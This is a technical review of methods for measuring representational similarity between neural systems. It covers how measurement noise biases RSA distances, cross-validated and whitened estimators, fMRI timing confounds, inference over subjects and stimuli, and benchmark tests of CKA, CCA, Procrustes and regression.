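Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the true response patterns to two stimuli, and let $e_i$ and $e_j$ be the measurement errors, with independent noise of variance σ² in each of the p features. The expected squared distance between the measured patterns is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert (x_i+e_i)-(x_j+e_j)\rVert^2=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+2p\sigma^2 .$$

Products of signal and noise average to zero because the errors are negative as often as positive. The squared errors are never negative, so they add up, with each feature adding σ² from each of the two patterns.

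With a true squared distance of 100, 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.5 per feature in each pattern, the measured squared distance averages 1,100. For Gaussian noise its standard deviation is only about 49, so a second measurement would be inflated by nearly the same amount. Two identical patterns would have an average measured squared distance of 1,000.

Recording ten times as many features of the same kind does not reduce the relative error, because the true value and the estimate both grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 11,000. Averaging ten presentations of each stimulus divides the noise variance by ten and brings the original estimate down to 200.

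If the noise is the same for all stimuli, every entry of the RDM grows by the same amount on average. True distances of 100 and 200 might become 1,100 and 1,200, which changes their ratio but not their order or difference. Pearson and Spearman correlations ignore an added constant, so this inflation alone does not change them. Random errors in the distances still lower the correlations. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 50 across pairs and the errors have one of 49, even a perfect model reaches a Pearson correlation of only about 0.7.

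The constant does affect CKA. Equal, independent noise adds pσ² to each diagonal entry of the expected uncentered Gram matrix. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and so avoids this inflation, but noise in the off-diagonal entries still enlarges its denominator and lowers the score of related systems.

### When noise changes the geometry

Suppose now that the noise variance differs between stimuli and that the errors for stimuli i and j have covariance $c_{ij}$ in each feature. The inflation of their squared distance becomes

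$$p\,(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2c_{ij}),$$

which can be different for every pair.

Unequal numbers of repeats are a common cause. Suppose three stimuli, A, B and C, are all truly 100 apart, with the same noise as before. A researcher averages ten presentations of A and of B but only five of C, after discarding trials on which the participant made a mistake. The expected distance is then 200 between A and B but 250 between C and either of the others. C wrongly appears farther from A and B than they are from each other, and a rank correlation doesn't fix this because the ranks are wrong too.

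Positively correlated errors make the measured distance between two stimuli smaller than independent errors would. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) simulated four stimuli with no signal and a noise correlation of 0.15 between successive stimuli. One model grouped stimulus 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The Pearson correlation between RDMs favored the first model in about 77% of the simulations, whereas an unbiased method would choose each model half the time.

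Correlation distance distorts the geometry even when the noise is equal for all stimuli. Noise pulls the correlation between two patterns toward zero, and the effect is strongest for weak patterns. With a noise variance of 0.5, two measurements of the same pattern have an expected correlation distance of about 0.09 if the signal variance across features is 5, and about 0.83 if it is 0.1. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte consider this a serious drawback, since a large correlation distance may mean only that both responses were weak.

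### Multiplying differences from separate runs

Cross-validated distances remove the inflation without requiring an estimate of its size, but they need at least two independent measurements of every stimulus. In fMRI, these usually come from separate runs, which are continuous periods of scanning. The calculation for one pair of stimuli has three steps.

1. In each run m, subtract one measured pattern from the other. The result is $\hat\delta_m=\delta+\xi_m$, the true difference plus the noise of that run.
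2. Take the dot product of the differences from two different runs.
3. Average over all pairs of different runs. With M runs, the estimate is

$$\tilde d=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq l}\hat\delta_m^\top\hat\delta_l .$$

Each dot product expands into $\delta^\top\delta$, the true squared distance, and three terms that contain noise. The term $\xi_m^\top\xi_l$ averages to zero because the noise is independent between runs, even if it differs between stimuli or is correlated among them within a run. An ordinary distance also includes the products of each run with itself, which contain the sum of squares $\xi_m^\top\xi_m$. Debiased CKA similarly leaves out the products of each sample with itself.

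The *crossnobis estimator*, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis, also accounts for noise that differs between features. It replaces each dot product with $\hat\delta_m^\top\Sigma^{-1}\hat\delta_l$, where Σ is the estimated covariance of the noise across features. This gives less weight to noisy voxels and to groups of voxels whose noise is correlated. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) recommend shrinking the sample covariance toward a simpler matrix, such as one containing only the variances, rather than using it directly, because there is rarely enough data to estimate the full covariance reliably.

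Cross-validated distances can be negative. Suppose that two stimuli evoke identical patterns in two voxels, and noise produces the differences (0.8, −0.5) in one run and (−0.3, 0.4) in the other. Their dot product is −0.44. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016) points out that the estimates scatter symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0. About half of them are therefore negative and should stay negative, like negative values of debiased CKA.

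The estimator has a higher variance because it discards M of the M² possible products between runs. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that this multiplies the noise-by-noise part of the variance by M/(M − 1) and leaves the signal-by-noise part unchanged. The table continues the example with a true squared distance of 100 and a noise variance of 0.5 in each run, and gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimate for Gaussian noise.

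| Number of runs | Ordinary squared distance | Cross-validated squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 ± 26 | 100 ± 35 |
| 5 | 300 ± 13 | 100 ± 13 |
| 10 | 200 ± 8 | 100 ± 8 |

With two runs, the cross-validated estimate is noticeably less precise than the estimate without cross-validation, but with five or more the difference hardly matters. Dividing a fixed amount of data into more independent parts therefore reduces the loss of precision.

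An unbiased distance also has a meaningful zero, which some comparisons need. For example, if distances between categories are twice those within categories in one model and four times those within categories in another, the two models' RDMs have a Pearson correlation of 1, so no correlation with brain data can tell them apart. The cosine between RDMs can, because it does not subtract the mean, provided the measured distances are unbiased.

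Cross-validation can also show whether a difference persists over time. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) multiplies differences between finger patterns from one scanning session by those from another. Only differences present in both sessions contribute on average. The accuracy of decoding the finger was already close to 100%, which left little room to detect a change, but the distance has no such ceiling.

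### How reliable the distances are in practice

Walther and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, compared three kinds of dissimilarity in simulations and four fMRI datasets: the accuracy of a classifier that tells two stimuli apart, Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, and correlation distance. Classification accuracy was much less reliable than the continuous measures, because it reduces each pattern to a right or wrong answer and because a shift of all the patterns between runs can cause the classifier to make errors. Normalizing by the noise covariance made all three kinds more reliable. Walther and colleagues recommend the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance over classification accuracy and correlation distance.

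They argue for cross-validation more because it is unbiased than because it is reliable. A reliability test cannot detect the kind of distortion that unequal repeats or a fixed stimulus order produces, because a false structure that recurs in every run is perfectly reliable.

Not all studies support the advice to use noise normalization. Ritchie (2022) tested it on three fMRI datasets and called its influence on reliability "unreliable". Schütt and colleagues instead measured how well the distances discriminate between models, and found that normalization helped in recordings from mouse visual cortex. Most of the gain came from dividing each cell's response by its standard deviation, and using the full covariance added only a little. In the simulations of *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that crossnobis performed better than ordinary squared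 Euclidean distance when noise was correlated across voxels.

### How the timing of a task can imitate a representation

In fMRI, correlated errors are hard to avoid. The blood response to a stimulus peaks about 6 seconds later and typically lasts more than 12, so the responses to successive stimuli overlap. Researchers separate them by regression. Let F be the recorded time series, with one column per voxel, and let T be the design matrix, whose columns give the expected time course of the response to each stimulus. The model is F = TB + E, where the rows of B are the true response patterns and E is noise. The estimated patterns are

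$$\hat B=(T^\top T)^{-1}T^\top F=B+(T^\top T)^{-1}T^\top E .$$

Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, derive the covariance that the last term creates between the errors for different stimuli:

$$(T^\top T)^{-1}T^\top\Sigma_E\,T(T^\top T)^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_E$ is the covariance of the noise between time points. The task's timing enters through T, and the slow drift of fMRI signals enters through $\Sigma_E$. Even if the noise has no correlation over time, the expression reduces to $\sigma^2(T^\top T)^{-1}$, which has nonzero off-diagonal entries wherever responses overlap.

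If two stimuli have expected time courses of length one with a dot product of 0.5, the errors in their estimated responses have a correlation of −0.5, because when regression assigns too much of the shared signal to one stimulus, it assigns too little to the other. Noise inflates their squared distance twice as much as it would without the overlap. Slow drift tends to have the opposite effect, making stimuli that are close in time look similar.

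Cai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a decision task that had 16 states. Only some transitions between states were possible, and their pattern divided the states into three categories. RSA of the orbitofrontal cortex showed the same three categories, as if the region represented the structure of the task. The researchers then put white noise through the same regression. On average, the resulting similarity matrix explained 84% of the variance in the off-diagonal entries of the matrix from the brain data.

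Skipping the regression did not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues took scans of people at rest, assigned them the event times of the task, and used the raw activity 6 seconds after each imaginary event. Spurious structure appeared again, and the bias predicted from the timing and the drift explained about half of its variance. In a real task, raw activity would also mix the responses to neighbouring events. Ridge regression reintroduces some of this mixing, because its penalty causes part of each response to be attributed to events close in time.

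The simplest remedy is to randomize the stimulus order separately for each run and participant, but tasks with learning or sequential decisions often require a fixed order. In that case, comparing patterns across runs removes the products of noise with noise. It does not remove any mixing of responses that recurs in every run, and it does not fully correct correlations for noise. Unlike crossnobis, a correlation has standard deviations in its denominator, and these still include noise. Similarities therefore come out too low, and a pattern can even seem more similar to another stimulus's pattern than to itself.

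Cai and colleagues propose Bayesian RSA, which estimates the covariance matrix U between the responses to different stimuli directly from the recorded time series. It searches for the U that makes the time series most probable, averaged over all the response patterns that U allows, without computing the pattern estimates that carry the structured errors. The model gives each voxel its own signal strength, noise level and degree of drift. It also estimates fluctuations that many voxels share and treats them as separate from the task. BrainIAK, an open-source toolkit for brain imaging, includes the method.

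In tests, the researchers added artificial signals to about 4% of the voxels in a region of resting-state scans. Bayesian RSA recovered the true similarities best when the signal was weak, while comparison across runs with noise normalization did better when it was strong. Bayesian RSA also works with a single run. Some bias remained in its estimates. Averaging over more simulated participants stopped improving the result before it reached the true matrix, and at the weakest signal the average mostly resembled the bias. Checking the fitted model on a held-out run guards against this bias. The check rejected the model in every simulation without a signal, but also in many with a weak signal.

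### Errors that RDM entries share

Two distances that involve the same stimulus are correlated even if the noise is independent across stimuli. The two pattern differences share one of their two error terms, so with equal noise variance their noise has a correlation of 0.5. If the noise is Gaussian and there are no true differences between the patterns, the squared distances have a correlation of 0.5² = 0.25. Distances with no stimulus in common are uncorrelated.

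Together, these modest correlations have a large effect. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that with K stimuli, compared with most other patterns of variation in the RDM, the average of all distances has K times the error variance, and differences between stimuli in their average distance to the rest have K/2 times the error variance. A Pearson correlation removes the overall average, but with 40 stimuli it still gives the same weight to patterns whose error variances differ by a factor of 20.

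Their remedy is to *whiten* the RDM, which means transforming it so that all patterns of variation have equal and uncorrelated errors. If $\tilde d$ lists the cross-validated distances, m lists the model's distances and V is the covariance of the errors, the whitened cosine is

$$\frac{\tilde d^\top V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{(\tilde d^\top V^{-1}\tilde d)\,(m^\top V^{-1}m)}} .$$

The exact V depends on the true distances, which are unknown. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore calculate V as if all true distances were zero, which requires only the noise covariance between stimuli. In their simulations, model selection with this approximation was close to the best achievable accuracy, and its advantage over the plain cosine grew with the number of stimuli.

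When noise is equal and independent, whitening has the same effect as centering the RDM, so the whitened cosine of ordinary squared distances is again linear CKA. Cross-validated distances instead give a version of CKA without the bias from measurement noise. With few stimuli, this version still has the same chance level as CKA because it keeps the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which it estimates from separate runs.

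As a result, whitened cosines are often close to 1, even for poor models. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest a baseline model in which all stimuli are equally far apart. For 41 stimuli and a representation with a participation ratio of 10, that model scores 0.5 without noise, so a score of 0.6 is only 0.1 above this baseline.

Diedrichsen and colleagues state that whitening never makes model comparison worse. Schütt and colleagues later found exceptions in the mouse recordings. Whitened measures were better on average, but unwhitened measures identified some visual areas more easily.

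### Inference to new subjects and new stimuli

A researcher who finds that model A beats model B usually wants to conclude that it would also do so with other subjects and stimuli. The common test computes the difference between the two models' scores for each subject and applies a t-test to these differences. This treats the subjects as a random sample but the stimuli as fixed, so the conclusion holds only for those stimuli.

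Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over a pool of 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set for each experiment. With 40 subjects, tests that accounted only for variation between subjects had false-positive rates of up to 60%, against a nominal 5%. Adding subjects made the problem worse, because one model always fits a particular set of stimuli slightly better by chance, and data from more subjects give a more precise estimate of that difference.

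The solution is to resample the stimuli as well. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of the same size from the measured stimuli, with replacement, and recomputes the scores each time to see how much they vary. Distances between two copies of the same stimulus must be left out, because they are zero in every RDM and would raise every model's score.

Resampling subjects and stimuli together overestimates the variance, however. The bootstrap over subjects already includes the measurement noise, and so does the bootstrap over stimuli, so the joint version counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining the three variance estimates:

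$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} .$$

Suppose that subjects contribute a variance of 1, stimuli 2 and noise 3, for a true total of 6. The separate bootstraps give 4 and 5, and the joint one gives 12. The corrected estimate is 2 · 9 − 12 = 6. (The exact formula includes small adjustments for the numbers of subjects and stimuli.)

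In simulations of fMRI data, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. It also matched the true variability when the researchers resampled mice, cells, images and repeats from a large set of mouse recordings. Their human fMRI dataset had only five subjects, so they could confirm the method for new stimuli but not for new people. Experiments with two monkeys have the same limitation.

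Models with adjustable parameters need a further safeguard because they can overfit the subjects and stimuli used to fit them. Schütt and colleagues fit such models on one set of subjects and stimuli and score them on distances among new stimuli in new subjects.

They also warn against reading much into a score significantly above zero. Physically similar images tend to evoke similar responses in almost any visual system, so even very different representations usually have positively correlated RDMs. A more informative test compares a model with its rivals and with the *noise ceiling*, the range of scores expected of the true model given the noise and the differences between subjects. The upper end is the score of the RDM that best fits all the subjects. The lower end comes from fitting an RDM to all subjects but one and scoring it on the subject left out.

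## Controlled experiments with a known right answer

The formulas in the preceding sections predict when each measure should fail, but not how often it does in practice. To find out, researchers use comparisons whose right answer they already know, usually because they trained the networks or simulated the data themselves.

### Finding the same layer in a second network

In the best-known test, from 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had the same architecture but different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. The right answer is the layer in the same position. Without the output layer there are nine candidates, so guessing succeeds 11.1% of the time. They repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformers that translate English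 into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, and the activity of a sublayer can be read at four points. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, it gives the lowest and highest percentages across the four points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
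| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| Guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA was right in all but about 6 of 810 searches. Without its normalization, it was right only 22.2% of the time. CCA did no better than guessing, and no truncation threshold for SVCCA revealed the layer structure.

CCA's chance level may explain this. Early layers of these networks are much larger than later ones. If every unit counts as a feature, the first layer has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 features, and one of the later layers has 2,304. With the 50,000 training images, that later layer has a chance score of 0.33 with the first layer of another network, but only 0.05 with the layer it should match. This bias favors the largest layers, whichever layer is being matched. A measure that always gave the same layer the highest score would be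 right 11.1% of the time.

The Transformer results fit this explanation. All sublayers have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of features. In this setting, CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The two experiments also differ in architecture and task, which could also explain the different results. Still, CCA ignores invertible linear maps in both, so its failure on the convolutional networks is weak evidence that ignoring such maps is a mistake. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) raises a similar objection. Kornblith and colleagues did not cross-validate regression or CCA, so both may have failed because of overfitting.

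A layer-matching test depends only on the order of the scores, so it can detect a bias that differs between layers but not one that adds the same amount to every score. Researchers therefore can't use success on this test to decide how to interpret a CKA of 0.6.

### Six tests and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark with six tests. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (items joined by links, such as papers that cite each other).

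- Two tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed. Pairs with less similar representations should differ more in accuracy, or in their individual outputs.
- Three tests use groups of five networks, and similarity should be higher within groups than between them. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, in how reliably an artificial hint in the input gives away the label, or in how much the training inputs were altered to add variety.
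- The last test compares layers within one network. Layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart.

No measure did best in all three domains. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on vision models and eleventh on graph models. Jaccard similarity, which compares a sample's nearest neighbors in the two systems, did best on vision models, and neighbor-based measures also did best on graph models. Procrustes similarity ranked in the top half in all three domains. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

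Rankings also changed from test to test. The table shows results for ResNet18 on images, then for BERT, a language model, on film reviews. The first and last columns are rank correlations with the known answer. In the middle two, 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly, and a random ordering would give 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

| Measure | Output differences | Random labels | Hints | Layer order |
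|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.30 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Regression | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.99 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.13 / −0.32 | 0.81 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.11 / 1.00 |

Sample size may partly explain why regression and CCA perform poorly on BERT. The benchmark computes BERT's 768-feature representations on a validation set of 872 sentences. Two unrelated representations of that size would score about 0.88 on plain CCA and in-sample regression, which leaves little room for scores to differ among related representations.

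Small preprocessing choices also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they first scale both matrices to the same overall size. On BERT's random-label test, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86.

The right answers in this benchmark are partly assumptions. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical behavior could still differ internally, in which case the benchmark would penalize a measure for detecting the difference. The same problem affects tests that use model families as the ground truth. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision models from several families, such as convolutional networks and Transformers. They expressed the gap between within-family and between-family similarity in standard deviations. RSA separated the families best (3.95), followed by Procrustes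 (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). The study did not include CKA.

This ranking shows which measures are sensitive to architecture, but it does not make regression a worse measure of shared information. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also finds that measures of linearly accessible information separate families poorly, and suggests that this information may be more consistent across families than geometry is. If so, the similar scores that regression gave different families were correct.

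### Brain data in true, shuffled and random order

Randomly shuffling the samples of one system gives a firmer ground truth, because it destroys any real correspondence with the other. Murphy and colleagues tested CKA on random matrices and then applied this control to brain data. They write that ordinary CKA can reach its maximum on unrelated data, although the chance formula limits the score to about 0.71 in the random-matrix test.

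The brain data came from THINGS, a public collection of object photographs and recordings of people viewing them. The fMRI data covered three people and 720 images. The MEG data (magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head) covered three people, 1,854 images and 39 sensors over the back of the head. Murphy and colleagues compared layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S with the recordings in their true order, with the recordings in shuffled order, and with Gaussian noise of the same size.

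Ordinary CKA was high for noise. For the fMRI data, it was only slightly higher in the true order than in shuffled order, and both scores rose from layer to layer in the same way. Debiased CKA was zero for noise and shuffled data, and slightly positive for fMRI data in the true order.

Ordinary CKA therefore responded to the true correspondence, but most of its score came from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, which contributes just as much after shuffling. Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. Where debiased CKA found alignment, ordinary CKA exceeded its shuffled control by roughly the debiased score. A researcher could have drawn similar conclusions from ordinary CKA by running the shuffled control, but without it every region and layer would have seemed to match.

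The debiased scores also reproduced a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual regions match early network layers and later regions match later layers. Murphy and colleagues also tested the effect of shuffling only some of the images. In V1, the debiased score for early layers fell gradually as the share of shuffled images grew. Shuffling had no effect in the left parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and had shown no alignment before shuffling.

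Murphy and colleagues propose that noise and shuffled recordings scored so differently because ordinary CKA detects a general pattern typical of neural data. As evidence, they generated noise that matched each voxel's real mean and standard deviation. This noise scored as high as plain noise, far from the score of the shuffled recordings.

The participation ratio offers a simpler explanation for the difference, one that doesn't require a pattern specific to brains. Gaussian noise with 720 samples and the roughly 1,000 voxels of V1 has a participation ratio of about 420. Matching the noise to each voxel's mean and standard deviation doesn't reproduce the correlations between real voxels. Shuffling the images preserves those correlations, so the shuffled recordings have a lower participation ratio. If it were 20, they would score less than a quarter as much as the noise against any given layer.

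Differences in the size of brain regions cause a related problem. V1 had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area had 112. By the chance formula, noise with as many voxels as V1 scores about twice as high against the same layer as noise with as many voxels as the smaller region. In MEG, using every time point in a longer window adds features and raises ordinary CKA in the same way.

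For the MEG data, debiased CKA showed no alignment, and ordinary CKA gave the same score in true and shuffled order. Murphy and colleagues suggest that more data or different preprocessing would improve the signal-to-noise ratio enough to reveal alignment, but they did not test this. Noise is a plausible cause because it lowers debiased CKA even for related systems, so the result could mean either that there is no correspondence or that noise hides it. Neither control can measure how much the limited number of recorded neurons or sensors lowered the scores, the objection Chun and colleagues raised.

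### Using shuffled controls

Shuffled controls work with any measure, but the value that indicates no similarity differs between measures. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports such controls for eight measures. Debiased CKA, RSA and distance correlation, a relative of CKA based on distances, fell to zero. Bures similarity stayed farthest from zero, as expected from its high chance level. The arccosine of CKA was π/2, the correct value for unrelated data because this measure is a distance.

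A second problem arises when a study reports only the highest score over all pairs of layers. One can recompute this maximum after every shuffle and use the results to set a threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the layers with the highest participation ratios then determine the threshold for CKA. Suppose that one pair of layers scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.05, and another scores 0.36 with a chance level of 0.35. The maximum is 0.40 and the threshold is about 0.35, so the corrected score is only 0.05, although the first pair exceeds its own chance level by 0.35. Correcting each pair before taking the maximum avoids this problem.

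Controls can also make different measures appear to agree more than they do. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) ranks 27 representations by RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, and the three rankings are alike. Much of the agreement comes from the gap between trained models and controls. Among the 16 representations that are not controls, the rankings agree much less, and CKA changes the order most.

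### Replacing the brain with a known network

When a model scores well against a real brain, nobody can check whether it is the right model. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, therefore used artificial networks in place of the brain. They chose six architectures, including convolutional networks, a vision Transformer and the recurrent CORnet-S. One network served as the target, and they recorded 3,000 units from each of its layers while it processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects. All six architectures were candidates, and the one that matched the target had usually been trained from different initial weights, so it was not an exact copy.

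Linear regression identified the right architecture for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, it matched a ResNet18 target to CORnet-S, which would lead a researcher to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because Han and colleagues used ridge regression with cross-validation.

CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target tested, although some wrong candidates came close. Using all the target's units widened the margin. These scores come from ordinary CKA, whose chance level differs between candidates, so the narrow margins should be interpreted with some caution.

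No candidate model will match the brain exactly, so a neuroscientist is more likely to ask which kind of architecture it resembles. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision Transformers with three targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. The two families' scores did not differ significantly for 15 target layers with CKA and for 10 with regression. Scores varied so much within each family that a study with a few models of each kind could easily favor the wrong one.

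The simulated responses contained no noise, so these results are an upper bound on how well the measures can work on real recordings. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A better regression score is therefore unlikely to reveal the brain's architecture.

Avitan and Golan added realistic noise, but they modeled human judgments instead of brain recordings. People had seen three images at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision networks to predict 4.5 million of these judgments. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgments as variable as human ones, fitted new transformations to all 20 networks, and compared how well the networks predicted the artificial judgments.

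In Avitan and Golan's tests on new images, the network that had generated the judgments predicted them best less than 80% of the time, even with 4.2 million training judgments, and less than half the time with 100,000. Random guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time. Cross-validation therefore did not prevent wrong identifications, and neither did giving every network the same number of features.

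The generating network was harder to identify if the transformation greatly changed its geometry or left it with a high effective dimensionality. Restricting the transformation made networks easier to identify but made their predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan caution that the size of this trade-off may differ for neural data.

### The winner depends on how responses arise

Each of these studies produces the responses in only one way, but Gao and colleagues varied the method. They simulated responses to 200 stimuli from a model with 20 features, then tested whether regression and RSA could distinguish it from a second model with the same features, except that five were replaced with random ones. The table shows how often each method identified the right model in 1,000 simulations, with RSA using correlation distance and a Pearson correlation.

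| Source of the responses | Regression | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Distances between stimuli, linear readout | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Distances between stimuli, S-shaped readout | 95.9% | 99.0% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. In the second row both methods are close to the maximum, which hides a real difference. With 100 stimuli, RSA was right 95.6% of the time and regression 87.3%.

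RSA had an advantage in the last two rows because Gao and colleagues generated those responses from correlation distances between the stimuli. With Euclidean distance, RSA lost that advantage and chose correctly only 85.4% and 83.4% of the time. These simulations show that a method does well when its assumptions match how the responses were generated, so they aren't evidence that RSA is generally better for responses that depend on geometry.

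Features that did not contribute to the responses also affected the methods differently. In the simulations with a weighted sum, raising the correlation among ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8 left regression almost unchanged but reduced RSA from 91.6% to 76.1%. Regression can give such features a weight near zero, while RSA includes them in every distance.

Rotating or rescaling the features affected each measure as its invariances predict. For example, scaling all the principal components to equal variance left regression unchanged but lowered the accuracy of both kinds of RSA, in one case almost to chance.

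Gao and colleagues also tested pattern component modeling (PCM) on simulated fMRI data with 121 voxels. PCM uses a model's features to predict how the responses to different stimuli should covary, then computes how probable the data are under that prediction plus noise. With independent noise in each voxel, PCM chose correctly 94.7% of the time, regression 92.3% and RSA with correlation distance 91.4%. With noise correlated between neighboring voxels, PCM's accuracy rose to 98.4%, while regression's fell to 86.5% and RSA's to 88.2%.

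PCM's lead may be partly due to an estimate of the noise covariance, which Gao and colleagues supplied to PCM but not to regression or correlation-distance RSA. RSA with crossnobis distances also used this estimate, but it identified the correct model only 66.5% of the time. That was better than squared Euclidean distance (59.8%) but far worse than correlation distance, so an unbiased distance does not guarantee a better choice between models.

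Gao and colleagues also tested whether fitting the features to the voxels by ridge regression first improves RSA. With low noise, fitting raised the right model's correlation with new data from 0.37 to 0.62, but it also raised the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59. With high, spatially correlated noise, fitting reduced correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%.

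## Experiments that alter representations and watch the score

Two trained networks usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences affect their similarity score. A cleaner experiment changes one thing about a representation and checks whether the score changes in line with the effect on function. The calculation with a scrambled principal component in the section on variance used this approach. The experiments here make similar changes to trained networks and brain recordings.

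### Deleting principal components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a measure should respond to changes that affect function and ignore those that don't. They took a layer of BERT and deleted its principal components in stages, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to predict whether a film review was positive. They counted a deletion as detected once the truncated layer scored as less similar to the original than did the same layer in a network trained from another random seed.

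For the last layer, the classifier was 80% accurate with all components in place, and guessing gives 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted at detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer has 768 units. As components were removed, its CKA similarity to the original layer stayed higher than a retrained network's would be until only about 23 components remained.

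The order follows from how the measures weight variance. If $\hat X$ keeps only some components of X, the scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\hat X)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad \mathrm{Procrustes}(X,\hat X)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}} .$$

With eigenvalues of 10, 3 and 1, deleting the two smaller components leaves CKA at 0.95 and Procrustes similarity at 0.85.

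Ding and colleagues also built a larger test from ten BERT networks with different seeds, each at 14 levels of deletion. They took the representation with the highest classifier accuracy as the reference and asked whether distance from it tracked the loss of accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA.

Deleting the smallest components first is the hardest test for CKA. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, instead deleted the largest first, using synthetic data whose i-th eigenvalue was proportional to $1/i^2$. CKA between the reduced and original data fell to 0.27 after one deletion and 0.14 after two, almost exactly as the formula predicts. The Procrustes score fell to 0.39 after one deletion, which matches the square of the similarity defined above (the similarity itself would be 0.63). The remaining components still held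 39% of the variance and everything they had encoded, so performance on a task that depended only on them would not have changed.

In a second experiment, Raju left the leading components unchanged and added noise to the rest. The data had 2,000 samples and 512 features, and the top 34 components explained 90% of the variance. CKA stayed above 0.999 when the noise in the other 478 components had a standard deviation of up to 0.01. It was above 0.99 at 0.05, fell below 0.95 at 0.20, and approached zero from 1.0 upward. A rank correlation between RDMs fell at slightly lower noise levels, dropping below 0.95 at 0.10.

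CKA therefore does respond to large enough changes in the tail. It depends on each component's variance, whatever the component's original rank, and strong noise can turn a minor component into a major one.

### Growing a match out of noise

Cloos and colleagues built up a match from noise instead of deleting parts of a perfect one. They started with a matrix of Gaussian noise and adjusted its entries by gradient ascent to raise its similarity to a monkey recording, until the score was close to 1. As the score rose, they trained decoders on the synthetic data to see whether it encoded the monkey's task variables.

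The five recordings came from different regions and tasks. In two of them, from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field, monkeys judged either the color or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The others covered reaching movements, object categories and visual textures.

Cloos and colleagues defined a good score as the one at which the decoder's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recording. For the prefrontal data, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. It also varied between recordings with the same measure. For angular Procrustes, it was slightly above 0.5 in the prefrontal data but more than 0.8 in the frontal eye field data. No fixed threshold for a good score can therefore be right for every measure and dataset.

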